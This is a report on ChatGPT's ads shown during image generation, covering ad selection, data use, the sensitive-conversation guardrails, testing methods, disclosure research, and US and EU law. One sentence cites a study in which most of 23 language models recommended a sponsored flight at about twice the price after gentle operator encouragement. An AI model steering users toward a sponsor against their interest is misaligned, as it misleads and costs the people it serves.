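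The system can also return no ad, which the engineers call "an ordinary, successful outcome". OpenAI still has a commercial reason to make this less common. The Information's *OpenAI Sign Deals With Magnite, PubMatic to Fill Unused ChatGPT Ad Space* reported that advertisers can now bid through Magnite's and PubMatic's software. The deals show that OpenAI regards some of the empty space as a loss. More bidders make it more likely that a good ad exists for an unusual conversation, so OpenAI can fill more of the space without lowering its standards.

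### What changes when the user is waiting for an image?

OpenAI hasn't said whether it chooses the ads shown during image generation with the same system it uses for other ChatGPT ads. It explains how it chooses ads on its help page, makes no exception there for image generation, and hasn't announced a separate system. The simplest assumption is that it uses one system for both.

It also hasn't said whether the ad is meant to relate to the requested picture. The check for sensitive conversations determines whether an ad may appear, but gives little indication of how the system chooses one. Digital Trends described this check as guardrails that analyse the context of the chat before "triggering a personalized ad". "Personalized" is too broad, because people who switch ads personalisation off still get ads.

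Even below text answers, an ad need not relate to the current conversation. Awan described a user who discusses hiking in Yosemite and shows an interest in certain shoes. If the shoes go on sale a few days later, an ad for them might appear while the user is asking how to revise a work email. An unrelated ad during image generation, such as the pet-food ad seen in November, could be chosen the same way, or it could equally be a poor match.

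Poor matches may be more common with images because many image requests reveal little about what a person might buy. Gopalratnam told AdExchanger that ads can appear without any direct intention to buy. For instance, someone who wants help formatting a résumé might see an ad for a graphic design platform. The birthday invitation could similarly lead to ads for party food or presents, but a request for a watercolour dragon suggests almost nothing to advertise. If personalisation is on, the orchestrator can search earlier chats for something relevant. Otherwise it can only show a loosely matched ad or none, and OpenAI's principles favour showing none.

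The time limit also differs. A slow ad system doesn't delay a text answer, according to EconoTimes, and an ad below the answer can still be useful if it arrives while the user is reading. An ad during image generation has to arrive before the image does. If the image takes 20 seconds and the search for an ad takes ten, only ten seconds are left to show the ad. OpenAI has given no time limit for either placement.

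The orchestrator may also have less text to work with. A finished text answer contains details the user didn't mention, such as brands or places. While ChatGPT is making a picture, the system has only the request and the earlier conversation.

### The data behind the choice

Two settings determine how much ChatGPT uses. One turns ads personalisation on or off. The other, called "Past chats and memory", lets a user keep personalisation but exclude earlier conversations. OpenAI lists the following signals:

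| Information | Personalisation on | Personalisation off |
|---|---|---|
| The current chat | Yes | Yes |
| General location and language | Yes | Yes |
| Other chats and saved memories | Yes, if "Past chats and memory" is also on | No |
| Ads the user has hidden or engaged with | Yes | No |
| Topics inferred for advertising | Yes | No |

With personalisation off, ChatGPT could still show an ad for picnic gear with the birthday invitation, because the hike is in the current chat, but not an ad for a tent the user had asked about last month in another chat. With personalisation on, the orchestrator uses only what the engineers call "nonsensitive information" from past conversations. Deciding what counts as nonsensitive takes judgement, because a series of questions about maternity clothes reveals something about a person's health even if the conversation isn't medical.

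AdExchanger's *OpenAI Says Sponsored Chats Are The Future* reports that OpenAI has introduced custom audiences, which let advertisers use their own data to target particular people by email address, phone number or Google advertising ID. A shop could use this to reach its existing customers in ChatGPT. OpenAI writes on its help page that it shows ads using information that "stays within ChatGPT", which seems inconsistent with using a list of addresses from a shop's database. It also mentions advertisers' "targeting selections" there but doesn't explain whether turning personalisation off removes a user from such lists.

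OpenAI's executives have also given different accounts of how much a person's identity matters. Samantha Jacobson, its vice president of monetisation partnerships, said at Advertising Week that "knowing who the person is, I think matters less" than what the person is trying to do. Digiday's *OpenAI would like to remind marketers* pointed out that this view suits a company that has promised not to hand over detailed data about its users. Yet Colleen Coulter, OpenAI's global ad solutions lead, praised custom audiences for adding "an entirely new layer of relevance".

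An OpenAI spokesperson said the company doesn't target ads with information from dots, its always-on AI assistants, including what they collect from connected apps. Digiday's *OpenAI hasn't ruled out ads in 'dots', its always-on AI assistant* reported this in a story about dots arriving on the Plus plan, which has no ads.

### Can uploaded photos or generated images influence ads?

OpenAI doesn't say whether it uses the photos that people upload, or the pictures that ChatGPT makes for them, to choose ads. Its list of signals mentions neither. This is the most important gap in what OpenAI has said about ads during image generation, because many people use the feature to edit pictures of themselves, their families and their homes.

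The list includes "what you're discussing in your current chat thread", and a photo is part of the thread in the ordinary sense. Suppose the user uploads a photo of the sister on a trail with her dog and asks ChatGPT to turn it into an invitation. If the user writes "keep the dog in", the ads system can use that text like any other detail. If nobody mentions the dog, an ad for dog food would require the system to analyse the photo or read another model's description of it. The orchestrator condenses conversations into text, but this doesn't rule out either method.

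A generated picture can hardly influence the ad shown while ChatGPT is still making it, but it could influence later ads if the system kept a description of it. The prompt probably reveals most of the same information, since the user has to describe what the picture should contain.

Outsiders could test this by creating new accounts and uploading photos with an obvious commercial subject, such as a dog or a pram. They would make the same neutral request each time, such as "make this a watercolour". If pet-food ads followed the dog photos much more often than the pram photos, the system would be using the pictures in some form. The test would need many accounts, because a single matching ad could easily be a coincidence.

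### What advertisers learn

Advertisers' reports contain only totals, and OpenAI says advertisers never receive a user's chats, memories, name, email address, precise location or IP address. A company sees any messages that a user chooses to send it through an ad.

Advertisers don't see the orchestrator's search queries either. Vijaye Raji, OpenAI's CTO of applications, told Adweek that advertisers should not expect reports on the prompts or inferred intentions behind their ads, according to Search Engine Journal. The picnic shop can find out how many people clicked on its ad, but not that one of them was planning a sister's birthday. Google's reports to advertisers do include search terms, although for some AI searches these are approximations of what the user wanted.

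A click creates a more direct connection. *How ChatGPT serves ads. Here's the full attribution loop*, a May 2026 post on the website Buchodi, provides the best public evidence on this. Its author recorded traffic from the phones of consenting research participants. The recordings show ads arriving as separate, structured items in the same data stream as ChatGPT's reply, while the model was still responding.

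One account in the study received six different ads in six conversations. A chat about tours of Beijing brought an ad for a Great Wall tour from GetYourGuide, and one about the NBA playoffs brought an ad for the ticket seller Gametime. Not every ad matched so well, and a user planning sightseeing in Beijing got an offer from Grubhub to deliver Chinese food. This pattern fits OpenAI's statement that it uses the current chat, but the author found no evidence either way on whether it also uses past conversations. Six ads on one account are too few to settle that, and the recordings were made before ads appeared during image generation.

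According to the post, the link a user clicks to reach the advertiser's website carries encrypted tokens that only OpenAI can read, along with ordinary campaign labels, such as "nbchinese" in Grubhub's link. The advertiser can't reconstruct the conversation from this, but it can guess the subject. OpenAI doesn't give advertisers the user's IP address, but a website normally receives it from the user's device when the page opens.

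Advertisers can also install OpenAI's tracking code, which stores one of the tokens in a cookie for 30 days and reports to OpenAI which products the visitor views. OpenAI can then connect a purchase with an earlier ad. The promise of privacy from advertisers limits what shops learn about a user's chats, but OpenAI may still learn what the user does in the shop.

### How the guardrails work

Datta told AdExchanger that ChatGPT receives "millions of requests per minute", so people can't review conversations individually. OpenAI uses machine-learning models based on its written policies to check each conversation. The models are meant to keep ads away from sensitive subjects and from moments when a user seems emotionally vulnerable.

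Datta said the models learn to distinguish people who discuss their own mental health, who should see no ads, from people who want to learn about mental illness, who may see them. If the same distinction applies to image requests, someone who asks for a classroom poster on the symptoms of depression might see an ad, but someone who asks for a drawing of "how my depression feels" should not.

Many requests fall between these two. A student who asks for the poster may be depressed, and people often describe their own troubles as a friend's. Photos make the judgement harder. Someone might upload a picture of a parent in a hospital bed and write only "make this a watercolour". The text doesn't mention illness, so the guardrails would have to use the photo to detect the situation, and OpenAI hasn't said whether they do.

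At one million requests a minute, even a check that errs only once in 10,000 requests would make 100 wrong decisions every minute. Some would only withhold a harmless ad, and others would involve users who see no ads anyway. OpenAI has given no error rate for the guardrails.

Some advertisers can use a tool called Negative Phrases to stop their ads from appearing in response to words they consider unsuitable. An airline might exclude "plane crash". OpenAI intends the tool for narrow requirements in a brand's own policies and limits it to qualifying advertisers, although Marketing Brew reported in October that it was becoming more widely available. The tool protects the brand's reputation more than the user, because another company's ad can still appear in the same conversation.

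### What outside testers can establish

OpenAI is also developing pilots with DoubleVerify and Integral Ad Science, which check for advertisers whether their ads appear in suitable places. The companies will assess how OpenAI applies its standards "in a controlled testing environment, without accessing private user conversations", according to the announcement quoted by PYMNTS. The pilots were at an early stage in October, and OpenAI hasn't said whether they cover image generation.

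Testers could write thousands of conversations, decide in advance which ones should carry no ads, and count the guardrails' mistakes. They could also change one detail at a time, such as "a friend's panic attacks" to "my panic attacks", and see whether the decision changes as it should. Repeating the test after each update would show whether the guardrails had become worse.

The test can't measure how often ads appear in unsuitable conversations in real use, because that also depends on what people talk about. Suppose the guardrails miss 2% of sensitive conversations in the test. At that rate, they would wrongly clear two in every 10,000 real conversations for ads if one in 100 is sensitive, and 20 if one in ten is. The miss rate could also be higher in practice, because invented conversations tend to be shorter and clearer than real ones, and the testers may not think of the cases that cause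 the most trouble.

To narrow this gap without sharing anyone's chats, OpenAI could run the testers' software inside its own systems on a random sample of real conversations and release only the totals. The testers would still have to trust OpenAI to draw the sample fairly, but advertisers and users would get an estimate of how well the guardrails work in real use.

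## Can the ad influence the image or be mistaken for it?

OpenAI says advertising doesn't affect what ChatGPT produces, but outsiders have no direct evidence of this for images. Even if the image is unaffected, a user could mistake the ad for a preview of the image or a recommendation from ChatGPT. The heading above the ad should prevent this if people read it.

### What OpenAI promises about the picture

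Read strictly, OpenAI's October promises don't cover influence on the picture. The wording Engadget quotes, that ads "remain separate from the image being created", is about where the ad appears, and the answer independence principle is about answers. OpenAI's help page fills most of this gap by saying that advertisers can't "shape, rank, or alter ChatGPT's responses", since a picture is a response in the ordinary sense. In the January version of the answer independence principle, OpenAI also promised to optimise answers for what is most helpful to the user. If that covers images, training the image model to favour products that sell would break the promise.

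Osmundson's report on the engineers' October post describes three kinds of separation. Ads and answers use different models and code, so the model that draws a birthday invitation isn't involved in the ad auction. The choice of ad doesn't feed back into the output, so a pet-food company winning the auction shouldn't cause the image model to add a dog. ChatGPT also doesn't wait for a slow ad, though this doesn't affect what the picture contains.

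An ad can enter the conversation only if the user passes it to ChatGPT through the ad's menu. ChatGPT may then refer to that discussion in later chats. An image the user requests afterwards could include the product, but only because the user had brought it up.

All of this is the company's own account. Asad Awan made the same promise in May, telling reporters that ads "do not influence the core organic model", according to Axios' *OpenAI launches self-serve ad platform* (2026). The traffic recordings in *How ChatGPT serves ads. Here's the full attribution loop* show that standard ads arrive as separate items, but this doesn't rule out an ad affecting the answer next to it.

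The promise matters because language models readily favour a sponsor when told to. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) describes an experiment by Wu and colleagues in which most of the 23 models tested recommended a sponsored flight at about twice the price after the operator gently encouraged them to. That experiment concerned text, but an operator could just as easily add a line about a brand to an image request.

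### How outsiders could test it

Testers could send identical prompts from accounts with and without ads and compare the pictures. The prompts should leave room for products without asking for any, such as "a family at breakfast" or "a walk in the park". The testers would decide in advance what to count, such as dogs, suitcases and visible brand names. The people counting wouldn't know which account each picture came from.

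Ad-free accounts are hard to find for comparison because free users who turn ads off can lose image generation. The comparison group would probably have to be Plus subscribers, who may simply get better service, as with waiting times. A difference in image quality would therefore not show that ads caused it.

A link between the ad and the picture wouldn't be enough to show influence either. Suppose ChatGPT adds a dog when it expands the request into a fuller description, and the ads system reads that description. Pet-food ads would then appear with pictures of dogs without having influenced them. But dogs would be no more common in pictures from accounts with ads than in those from accounts without ads. The evidence would be convincing if advertised products appeared more often in pictures from accounts with ads, and the increase was concentrated in pictures made while ChatGPT was showing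 ads for those products. The increase should also recur with new accounts and different prompts.

The test would need many pictures because the same prompt produces a different one each time. If dogs appear in 10% of park scenes on ad-free accounts, testers would need about 690 pictures from each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 15% at the usual 5% significance level. Detecting a rise to 11% would take nearly 15,000 from each. Even if dogs appeared equally often in two groups of 690, the true rates could still differ by about three percentage points.

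An easier test would use a logo that almost never appears in pictures by chance. A small business whose logo is a three-legged heron could buy ads, and testers could look for three-legged herons in pictures made while its ad was on screen. If none appeared in 1,000 pictures, the true rate would probably be below 0.3%. This test would detect a copied logo but not a general tendency to draw more picnic baskets.

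OpenAI could more easily settle whether an ad influences the image by fixing the random noise that a picture starts from, running the same request with and without an ad, and checking whether the results match. The outside pilots that Search Engine Journal describes check only whether ads appear in suitable conversations.

### Why a picture is easier to mistake

An ad card with a photograph looks different from a text answer above it. But during image generation, the user is waiting for a picture, and the first one to appear is an advertiser's. Search Engine Journal similarly suggested in October, before the test began, that a visual ad at this moment could feel "more native to the experience" than one below text.

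Suppose a user asks for an invitation to a lakeside picnic, and an ad for a picnic set, photographed beside a lake, appears under the progress graphic. The user might think the photograph is an early version of the invitation, or that ChatGPT is suggesting what to bring. Once the finished invitation appears, the user will see that the photograph wasn't a draft, but they may still remember the picnic set as ChatGPT's advice.

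The pet-food ad seen in November was less likely to be mistaken for part of the picture, because the picture had nothing to do with dogs. Better-targeted ads would be more useful, but also easier to confuse with the picture or with advice.

The best safeguard is the heading, "Here's an ad while we create your image," which identifies the ad and makes clear that the user's picture is still to come. People who read it are unlikely to be confused, but users may notice large photographs first. A small "Ad" label like the one on standard ads is easier to miss than the heading.

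The ad's position makes it a little less likely to be mistaken for the image, because it sits below the progress graphic instead of inside it. But it is still in the part of the screen the user is watching.

The ad disappears when the picture is ready, so the two never appear together and nobody can save the wrong image by mistake. But the heading disappears too, and a user who only half noticed it can't look again. Asking ChatGPT about it afterwards won't help much, because OpenAI says the chatbot can't see ads by default. The user would have had to share the ad through its menu before the picture was ready.

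### Do people notice ads inside chatbot answers?

ChatGPT's ads appear outside its answers, but most experiments on chatbot advertising put the promotion inside the answer. For *GenAI Advertising* (2024), Tang, Sun and colleagues built a chatbot that resembled ChatGPT and mentioned products in its replies. About 60 of their 179 participants used a version with a sponsorship label, and about half of those participants missed the label. In the groups with ads, between 67% and 88% of participants noticed products or brands, but fewer recognised them as advertising, and some mistook the links for sources.

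Only three or four people clicked on the label, while about 18 asked the chatbot about the ads or told it to stop showing them. People unsure about an ad in ChatGPT may also ask the chatbot, which by default has no record of the ad.

In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) asked 2,012 people to choose an e-book through a search page or a chatbot. One book in five was sponsored. Afterwards, participants said whether they had noticed any bias and, if so, which books the system had promoted. The last column shows how accurately they identified the sponsored books, with a score of zero for anyone who reported no bias.

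| How the system promoted sponsored books | Chose a sponsored book | Identified promoted books |
|---|---|---|
| Search page listed them near the top, no label | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot showed them first, neutral wording, no label | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot argued for them, no label | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Chatbot argued for them, with a label and a warning | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot argued for them and hid its intent | 40.7% | 9.5% |

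The label and warning roughly doubled the identification score but didn't significantly reduce the share of people who chose a sponsored book. The score probably understates how many people saw the label, because the question was about bias. Salvi and colleagues suggest that some participants may not have connected a "Sponsored" label with a biased chatbot.

*LLMAdBench* (2026) compared pairs of responses that differed only in where the ad appeared. Disclosing the sponsorship changed which position people preferred, but this doesn't show whether they recognised the ad. *Ads for Agents* (2026) concludes from earlier work that users often miss ads in chatbot answers even when they are disclosed. It also notes that researchers wrote the ads and prompts in those studies, so real campaigns may give different results.

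The risk is probably lower for ads during image generation than these results suggest. In the experiments, the same reply contained both the advice and the promotion, so participants had to work out which part a company had paid for, whereas ChatGPT's ad has its own space and heading. Still, about half of the people in Tang and colleagues' labelled groups overlooked the label, so a label is weak evidence that users recognize an ad.

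### Do people notice ads shown separately?

Like native advertising on websites, an ad shown during image generation is a separate item that can resemble the content around it. In *Going Native* (2016), Wojdynski and Evans studied how the position and wording of a disclosure affect whether readers recognise native ads. In June, OpenAI changed the position and wording of the disclosure on its standard ad.

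The experiment closest in timing is in *Optimizing Monetization Strategies for Generative AI Firms* (Rosendo-Rios and Shukla, 2026), which reports four studies with 1,063 participants in total. In one study, an imitation of ChatGPT showed a separate ad between the user's query and the results. Text, image and video ads made no significant difference to how engaged people were with their search. This suggests that a picture is no more disruptive than text, but it doesn't show that people recognise the picture as an ad, since someone who mistakes an ad for a helpful suggestion may still be engaged.

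A notice that appears by itself seems easier to remember than a label in a corner. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) reports an experiment in which some participants saw a notice about the chatbot's persuasive intent before they began to chat, and 79.1% of 497 people recalled it at the end. The heading in ChatGPT similarly appears when the user has little else to read, so recognition would probably be higher than in Tang and colleagues' study.

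However, recall is an unreliable measure. In the same experiment, 29.5% of the 509 people in the control group said they had seen a label identifying the chatbot as AI, but there was no label. A test of ChatGPT's new ads would need a similar control group that saw no ad. Researchers could show the other participants a realistic waiting screen and, as soon as the finished picture appeared, ask them what the photographs on that screen had been. They should include ads closely related to the requested picture, since those are the easiest to mistake for it.

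### What US law requires

In a December 2015 summary for businesses, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer-protection law, described an ad that looks like an article, video or game as deceptive if consumers can't readily identify it as an ad (FTC, 2015). The FTC's *Enforcement Policy Statement on Deceptively Formatted Advertisements* gives the full reasoning.

Section 5 of the FTC Act prohibits deceptive practices. An ad's format is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about what the ad is or who it comes from, and if the mistake is material, meaning likely to affect what they do. The format can break the law even if every statement about the product is true.

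The FTC judges whether an ad's format is misleading by the "net impression" of the whole ad, including how closely it resembles the surrounding content, what people expect in that setting, and whether any disclosure is prominent and clear. Some ads need little explanation. The FTC's example is a picture of a sports car with an invitation to come and drive it, which readers would probably recognise as an ad even among news stories.

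By this standard, the ChatGPT ad format as described is probably lawful. The heading uses the plain word "ad" and appears at the same time as the photographs, and the "Learn more" button in OpenAI's mock-up also looks commercial. A user who takes in the whole screen should understand that a company paid for the photographs.

The main doubt is about people who don't take in the whole screen. Under the FTC's standard, an ad can be deceptive if it misleads "a significant minority" of reasonable consumers, though the FTC gives no percentage. The FTC also considers the people an ad targets, so the relevant users for a picnic ad might be those who had just asked for a picture of a picnic. If a substantial share of them mistook the ad's photographs for a preview of their image, the heading would have failed, however clear its wording.

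Mistaking the ad for a preview of the image could easily be material, because someone who taps it to enlarge it opens the advertiser's website instead. The FTC treats this kind of unintended interaction as material, and it doesn't accept that a later page revealing the truth corrects the first impression. The user may not even notice that the page is an advertiser's, because the standard ads recorded in spring opened advertisers' sites inside the ChatGPT app.

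The FTC expects a disclosure to be in the main language of the ad, but OpenAI says an ad's language can differ from that of the conversation or the interface. If a Spanish ad appeared under an English heading, some Spanish speakers might not understand the disclosure.

If a cereal company paid for its box to appear in a generated breakfast scene, OpenAI could face a deception case for telling users that ads don't influence ChatGPT's responses, even if the picture made no claim about the cereal. The FTC presumes that express claims like OpenAI's are material. By contrast, FTC staff have generally not required an on-screen label for product placement on television. If a programme merely shows a product and makes no factual claim about it, knowing about the payment is unlikely to change what viewers do.

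## Who can avoid the ads, and what would European law require?

People who pay for Plus or Pro can make images in ChatGPT without seeing ads. Free users can also turn ads off, but they probably lose image generation if they do.

### The ways out and what they cost

| Option | Ads during image generation | Can the user make images? | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plus or Pro | None | Yes | At least $20 a month |
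| Ads-Free setting on the Free plan | None | Probably not | Fewer messages and tools |
| Temporary Chat | None | Unclear | No saved history |
| Hiding an ad | Others can follow | Yes | A little effort each time |
| Turning ads personalisation off | Still shown | Yes | Possibly less relevant ads |

Plus is the cheapest plan without ads, as TechRadar's *Your ChatGPT is about to get ads* pointed out in January. It costs $240 a year, and users can't pay a smaller fee just to remove the ads. A Go subscriber would have to pay another $12 a month to avoid them.

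Free users can turn off ads in exchange for fewer messages, but Go subscribers, who pay $8 a month, can't use this Ads-Free setting unless they first return to the Free plan. Axios' *OpenAI tests ads in ChatGPT* reported in February that Go subscribers could opt out too, but OpenAI had offered this only to Free users and now excludes Go subscribers on its help page.

Hiding an ad removes only that ad. During image generation this helps little, because the ad disappears anyway when the picture is ready, and another may appear with the next request. Reporting an ad hides it and also sends it to OpenAI for review.

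Turning personalisation off changes which ads appear, but not whether they appear.

Users can also look at something else while they wait. According to OpenAI's *Images in ChatGPT*, they can keep using ChatGPT while it creates an image, which may take a few minutes for a complex request. OpenAI doesn't say whether the ad stays in the original chat when the user opens another.

### Does turning ads off also turn images off?

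Users who choose Ads-Free, the free way to avoid ads, most likely can't make images, but OpenAI's descriptions differ. On its help page, OpenAI first describes the option as having "no access to tools like images", then writes further down that some tools "may be unavailable, such as image generation or deep research". On its page about images, it lists the feature as available on all tiers and mentions no exception for Ads-Free. OpenAI also warns that the options for avoiding ads may vary by region and over time.

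Users could easily miss the effect on image generation when changing the setting. They open the ads controls, select "Change plan to go ad-free" and then "Reduce message limits". They then see a prompt which, according to OpenAI's summary, explains that ads allow more access and that going without them lowers the message limits. The summary doesn't mention images. If the prompt doesn't either, some users will discover the loss only when they next ask for a picture.

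Users who turn off ads can turn them back on at any time. The Standard-Examiner column *Ad-free on ChatGPT* recommends staying ad-free for casual chats and turning ads back on when the limits run out or for heavier work such as making images. This reduces the number of ads below text answers, but it doesn't help people who object specifically to ads during image generation, because that is when they have to turn ads back on.

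### Can people make images in Temporary Chat?

OpenAI shows no ads in Temporary Chats, so if image generation works there, users can make pictures for free without seeing ads.

It's unclear from OpenAI's current pages whether people can generate images in Temporary Chat. *Temporary chat in ChatGPT* covers history, memory, training and uploaded files, but not image generation, and the page on images doesn't mention Temporary Chat. In 2025, people complained in a thread called *Temporary Mode* on OpenAI's community forum that their images came out as blank grey squares. One of them called this a bug, and OpenAI may have fixed it since.

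Even if image generation works in a Temporary Chat, the user has to download the picture before leaving, because an unsaved Temporary Chat can't be reopened. Saving the chat turns it into a regular one, where ads could presumably appear when the user revises the picture later.

The Standard-Examiner column says that the context of a temporary conversation can still determine which ad appears. OpenAI's statement is better evidence of how the product is meant to work, but testing a Free account in the United States would answer both questions.

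### Is this a fair exchange?

When OpenAI set out its principle of choice and control in January, its only example of a way to avoid ads was a paid plan. The version on the help page adds "a free no-ads option with additional limits". Losing image generation is one of those limits, so OpenAI is keeping the promise as written.

The argument for this exchange is that images cost money to make. OpenAI delayed releasing ChatGPT's built-in image generator to free users in 2025 because demand was so high, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's built-in image generator for ChatGPT is now available to free users*. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had said they would get three images a day. Advertising lets OpenAI pay for more computing without charging these users. OpenAI says the ad-supported plan helps keep ChatGPT available to more than a billion people a week, many of whom would presumably rather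 see a short ad than pay $20. Those who object to the ads can use another company's image generator.

The case against it is that the free option gives users no real choice about ads during image generation. Someone who uses ChatGPT for text can accept fewer messages to avoid ads, but someone who wants to make a birthday invitation for free has to accept the ads or go without the invitation. There is also no setting that removes ads only during image generation, so a user who would accept the standard ads below answers has to refuse those too.

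It is reasonable to ask people to see ads in return for expensive computing, but the cost justifies a low limit on ad-free images better than it justifies allowing none. OpenAI already limited the number of free images before it sold any ads. If it allowed Ads-Free users one or two images a day, they would have a real choice and OpenAI's costs would stay limited. The cost argument is also weaker for Go subscribers, who already pay something towards the computing.

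### Accounts belonging to people under 18

OpenAI shows no ads to accounts it identifies as under 18, based on age information in the account and, where available, a model that predicts age. The model uses the user's stated age, the age of the account, the times of day it is used, patterns of use over time and the general topics discussed. A 15-year-old who gave a false date of birth could therefore still be excluded from ads.

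OpenAI gives no error rates on its help page. Suppose 100,000 of a million accounts belong to teenagers, and the model gets 5% of each group wrong. It would treat 5,000 teenagers as adults and 45,000 adults as teenagers. A more cautious model would misclassify fewer teenagers but more adults.

If the model mistakes a teenager for an adult, the teenager could see ads during image generation, chosen partly from past chats if personalisation is on. They might also see ads with mature content, which OpenAI limits to eligible logged-in users. If the model mistakes an adult for a teenager, the adult sees no ads but may get the teen version of ChatGPT, which can show privacy reminders before an image upload. OpenAI loses advertising income from that adult, so it has a commercial reason to treat doubtful cases as adults, although its duty to protect children is a reason to treat them as teenagers.

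Even a perfect model would miss children who use someone else's account. A six-year-old who asks for a purple dinosaur on a parent's phone will see whatever ad ChatGPT selects for the parent. People who aren't logged in have no account to check, and OpenAI says the ads they see are suitable for all audiences. Parents who have linked a teenager's account to their own may be able to block image creation on the teenager's account.

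### What has reached Europe

Standard ads reached Europe in late August 2026, but ads during image generation apparently have not. The November sightings gave no sign of a release outside the United States, and Pplware wrote in October that it was unclear when or in what form the ads would reach Europe.

OpenAI did not initially offer personalised ads in Switzerland or the European Economic Area, which consists of the EU, Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway. Help Net Security's *Free ChatGPT users get ads picked from whatever they just asked about* reported that ads there depended on the user's current question, rough location and device, and that OpenAI would ask people before personalising them. If the new ads followed the same rules, an earlier chat about dogs couldn't be the reason a user saw a pet-food ad during an unrelated image request.

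### ChatGPT's status under the Digital Services Act

On 31 August 2026, the EU made ChatGPT subject to the strictest level of rules in its Digital Services Act, which regulates online services. The European Commission's announcement, *Commission Designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox Under Digital Services Act*, classifies ChatGPT as a very large online search engine because it can search the web, and also calls it a "hybrid service".

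The threshold for designation is 45 million average monthly users in the EU. ChatGPT had 159.1 million, according to PPC Land's *ChatGPT faces EU risk rules after declaring 159.1 million users* (2026), which took the number from the European Commission's list of designated services. OpenAI supplied the figure, and the Commission doesn't vouch for the method. *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026) describes it as a count of search users, so it leaves out people who only chat or make pictures.

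OpenAI has four months from notification to comply with the additional duties. The Commission gives the deadline as "by January 2027", and PPC Land puts it at the end of December. MLex's *ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox receive designations under EU’s DSA* (2026) gave the end of November, but that would be only three months after notification.

The designation doesn't automatically bring every advertising rule with it. In the text of the act published by the Council of the EU, the relevant duties apply to different kinds of service:

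| Duty | Article | Services it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Fair interface design | 25 | Online platforms |
| Ad labelling | 26 | Online platforms |
| Protection of minors | 28 | Online platforms |
| Assessing and reducing risks | 34 and 35 | Very large platforms and search engines |
| Public ad repository | 39 | Very large platforms and search engines |

The Commission classified ChatGPT as a search engine, but TNW's *ChatGPT Ads hits $1B annualised* points out that Article 26's ban on ads based on sensitive personal data is written for online platforms, which let users share content with the public, as Reddit does. The rest of Article 26 and Articles 25 and 28 are also written for platforms, though PPC Land lists Articles 26 and 28 among the rules that matter for ads on the newly designated services.

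OpenAI's filings don't settle whether image generation in ChatGPT counts as a platform under EU law. OpenAI's *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter* cites Article 24, part of which applies only to platforms. But the report covers a public catalogue of user-made chatbots and a developer forum as well as ChatGPT, and the catalogue and forum look much more like platforms than a private request for an image does.

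### How the platform duties would apply to these ads

If Article 26 applied, OpenAI would have to show users in real time that they were looking at an ad, whose ad it was and who had paid for it. The heading above the ad meets the first requirement. The article also requires the ad to give easy, direct access to the main reasons the user is seeing it. OpenAI's "About this ad" menu option is meant to provide this, but a user might have only 20 seconds to find and read the explanation before the ad disappears. Keeping the ad and its explanation in the user's ad history would help.

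Article 28 requires a high level of privacy, safety and security for minors. It bans ads based on profiling when the service is "aware with reasonable certainty" that the user is a minor. OpenAI's policy goes further by excluding users identified as minors from all ads. If the age model missed a teenager and OpenAI showed them profiled ads, the company would not necessarily breach the ban, because it might not have been reasonably certain of their age. The act also doesn't require services to collect more personal data to establish a user's age.

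Article 25 prohibits interfaces that deceive users or seriously impair their ability to make free and informed decisions. A photograph that people mistook for a preview of their image would raise this issue, much as it would under US law. An Ads-Free prompt that didn't mention the loss of image generation would also raise it. The article also lets the Commission issue guidance on repeatedly asking people to reconsider a choice. When Ads-Free users reach a limit, ChatGPT may show a banner inviting them to upgrade or turn ads back on. One such banner gives users useful information, but showing it often could pressure them.

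Article 25 doesn't cover practices that fall under the EU's laws on unfair commercial practices or data protection, so a misleading ad might come under consumer law instead, whether or not ChatGPT is a platform.

### What OpenAI must do as a search engine

Very large search engines clearly have a duty to assess risks. The assessment must cover children's rights, consumer protection, and how the service selects and presents ads. OpenAI could therefore have to address confusing labels or errors in age prediction as risks, even if Articles 25, 26 and 28 don't bind it directly.

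Slaughter and May's *ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox join the DSA big leagues* notes that OpenAI must also assess risks before releasing a feature likely to have a critical impact on those risks. A new ad position alone may not have such an impact. The firm adds that people have already raised questions with the Commission about the transparency and targeting of ChatGPT's ads.

OpenAI must also publish a searchable repository of the ads it shows in the EU. Each entry has to include the ad's content, the advertiser, who paid for the ad, when it ran, any targeting of particular groups and the number of people reached. OpenAI has to keep the entry available for a year after the ad last appears. That year is a retention period, so the repository could start with much less than a year of ads, although Digital Trends wrote that OpenAI must publish a year's worth by January.

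The Commission has enforced this duty before. In December 2025 it fined the social network X €120 million over failures in its ad repository and other breaches, according to PPC Land.

The repository would have to include the advertiser's pictures for ads shown during image generation, but Article 39 doesn't require OpenAI to record where an ad appeared on the screen. A researcher could learn that a pet-food company's ad reached 200,000 people in France, but not how many of them saw it while waiting for an image. OpenAI could add the placement voluntarily. Otherwise, researchers approved by the Irish regulator could request the data under Article 40 if they needed it to study systemic risks in the EU.

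## What is the placement worth to advertisers and to OpenAI?

OpenAI hasn't published prices or results for ads shown during image generation, so any estimate of their value has to start from the prices of other ChatGPT ads, which have fallen a long way since February. On plausible assumptions, the new ads could bring in tens of millions of dollars a year in the United States, a small addition to OpenAI's advertising revenue.

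### What advertisers gain and lose

The clearest gain is room for pictures. An ad with four to six images, as in the October beta, can show a tent packed, pitched and in use, for example. The user has little else to look at while waiting. Clicking is also less disruptive than usual, because the user can browse a shop while the image is being made.

The main drawback of showing ads during image generation is probably weaker buying intent, meaning that users are further from a purchase. Clicks on Meta's ads cost a third to a fifth as much as clicks on Google's search ads, according to Adthena figures in Digiday's *OpenAI turns on cost-per-click ads inside ChatGPT*. Digiday attributes the difference to people browsing on social media but searching for something specific on Google. A ChatGPT conversation comparing running shoes resembles a search, but a request for a watercolour dragon is closer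 to browsing. David Dugan, who runs OpenAI's ad sales, said in June that roughly 20% of ChatGPT queries have direct commercial intent, according to TechWyse's *OpenAI Adds AI-Generated Ad Creation to ChatGPT Ads Manager*. OpenAI has not given a figure for image requests, but the share is probably lower.

The ad is also on screen for only about 20 seconds, so someone who decides a minute later that they want the tent has to remember who sells it.

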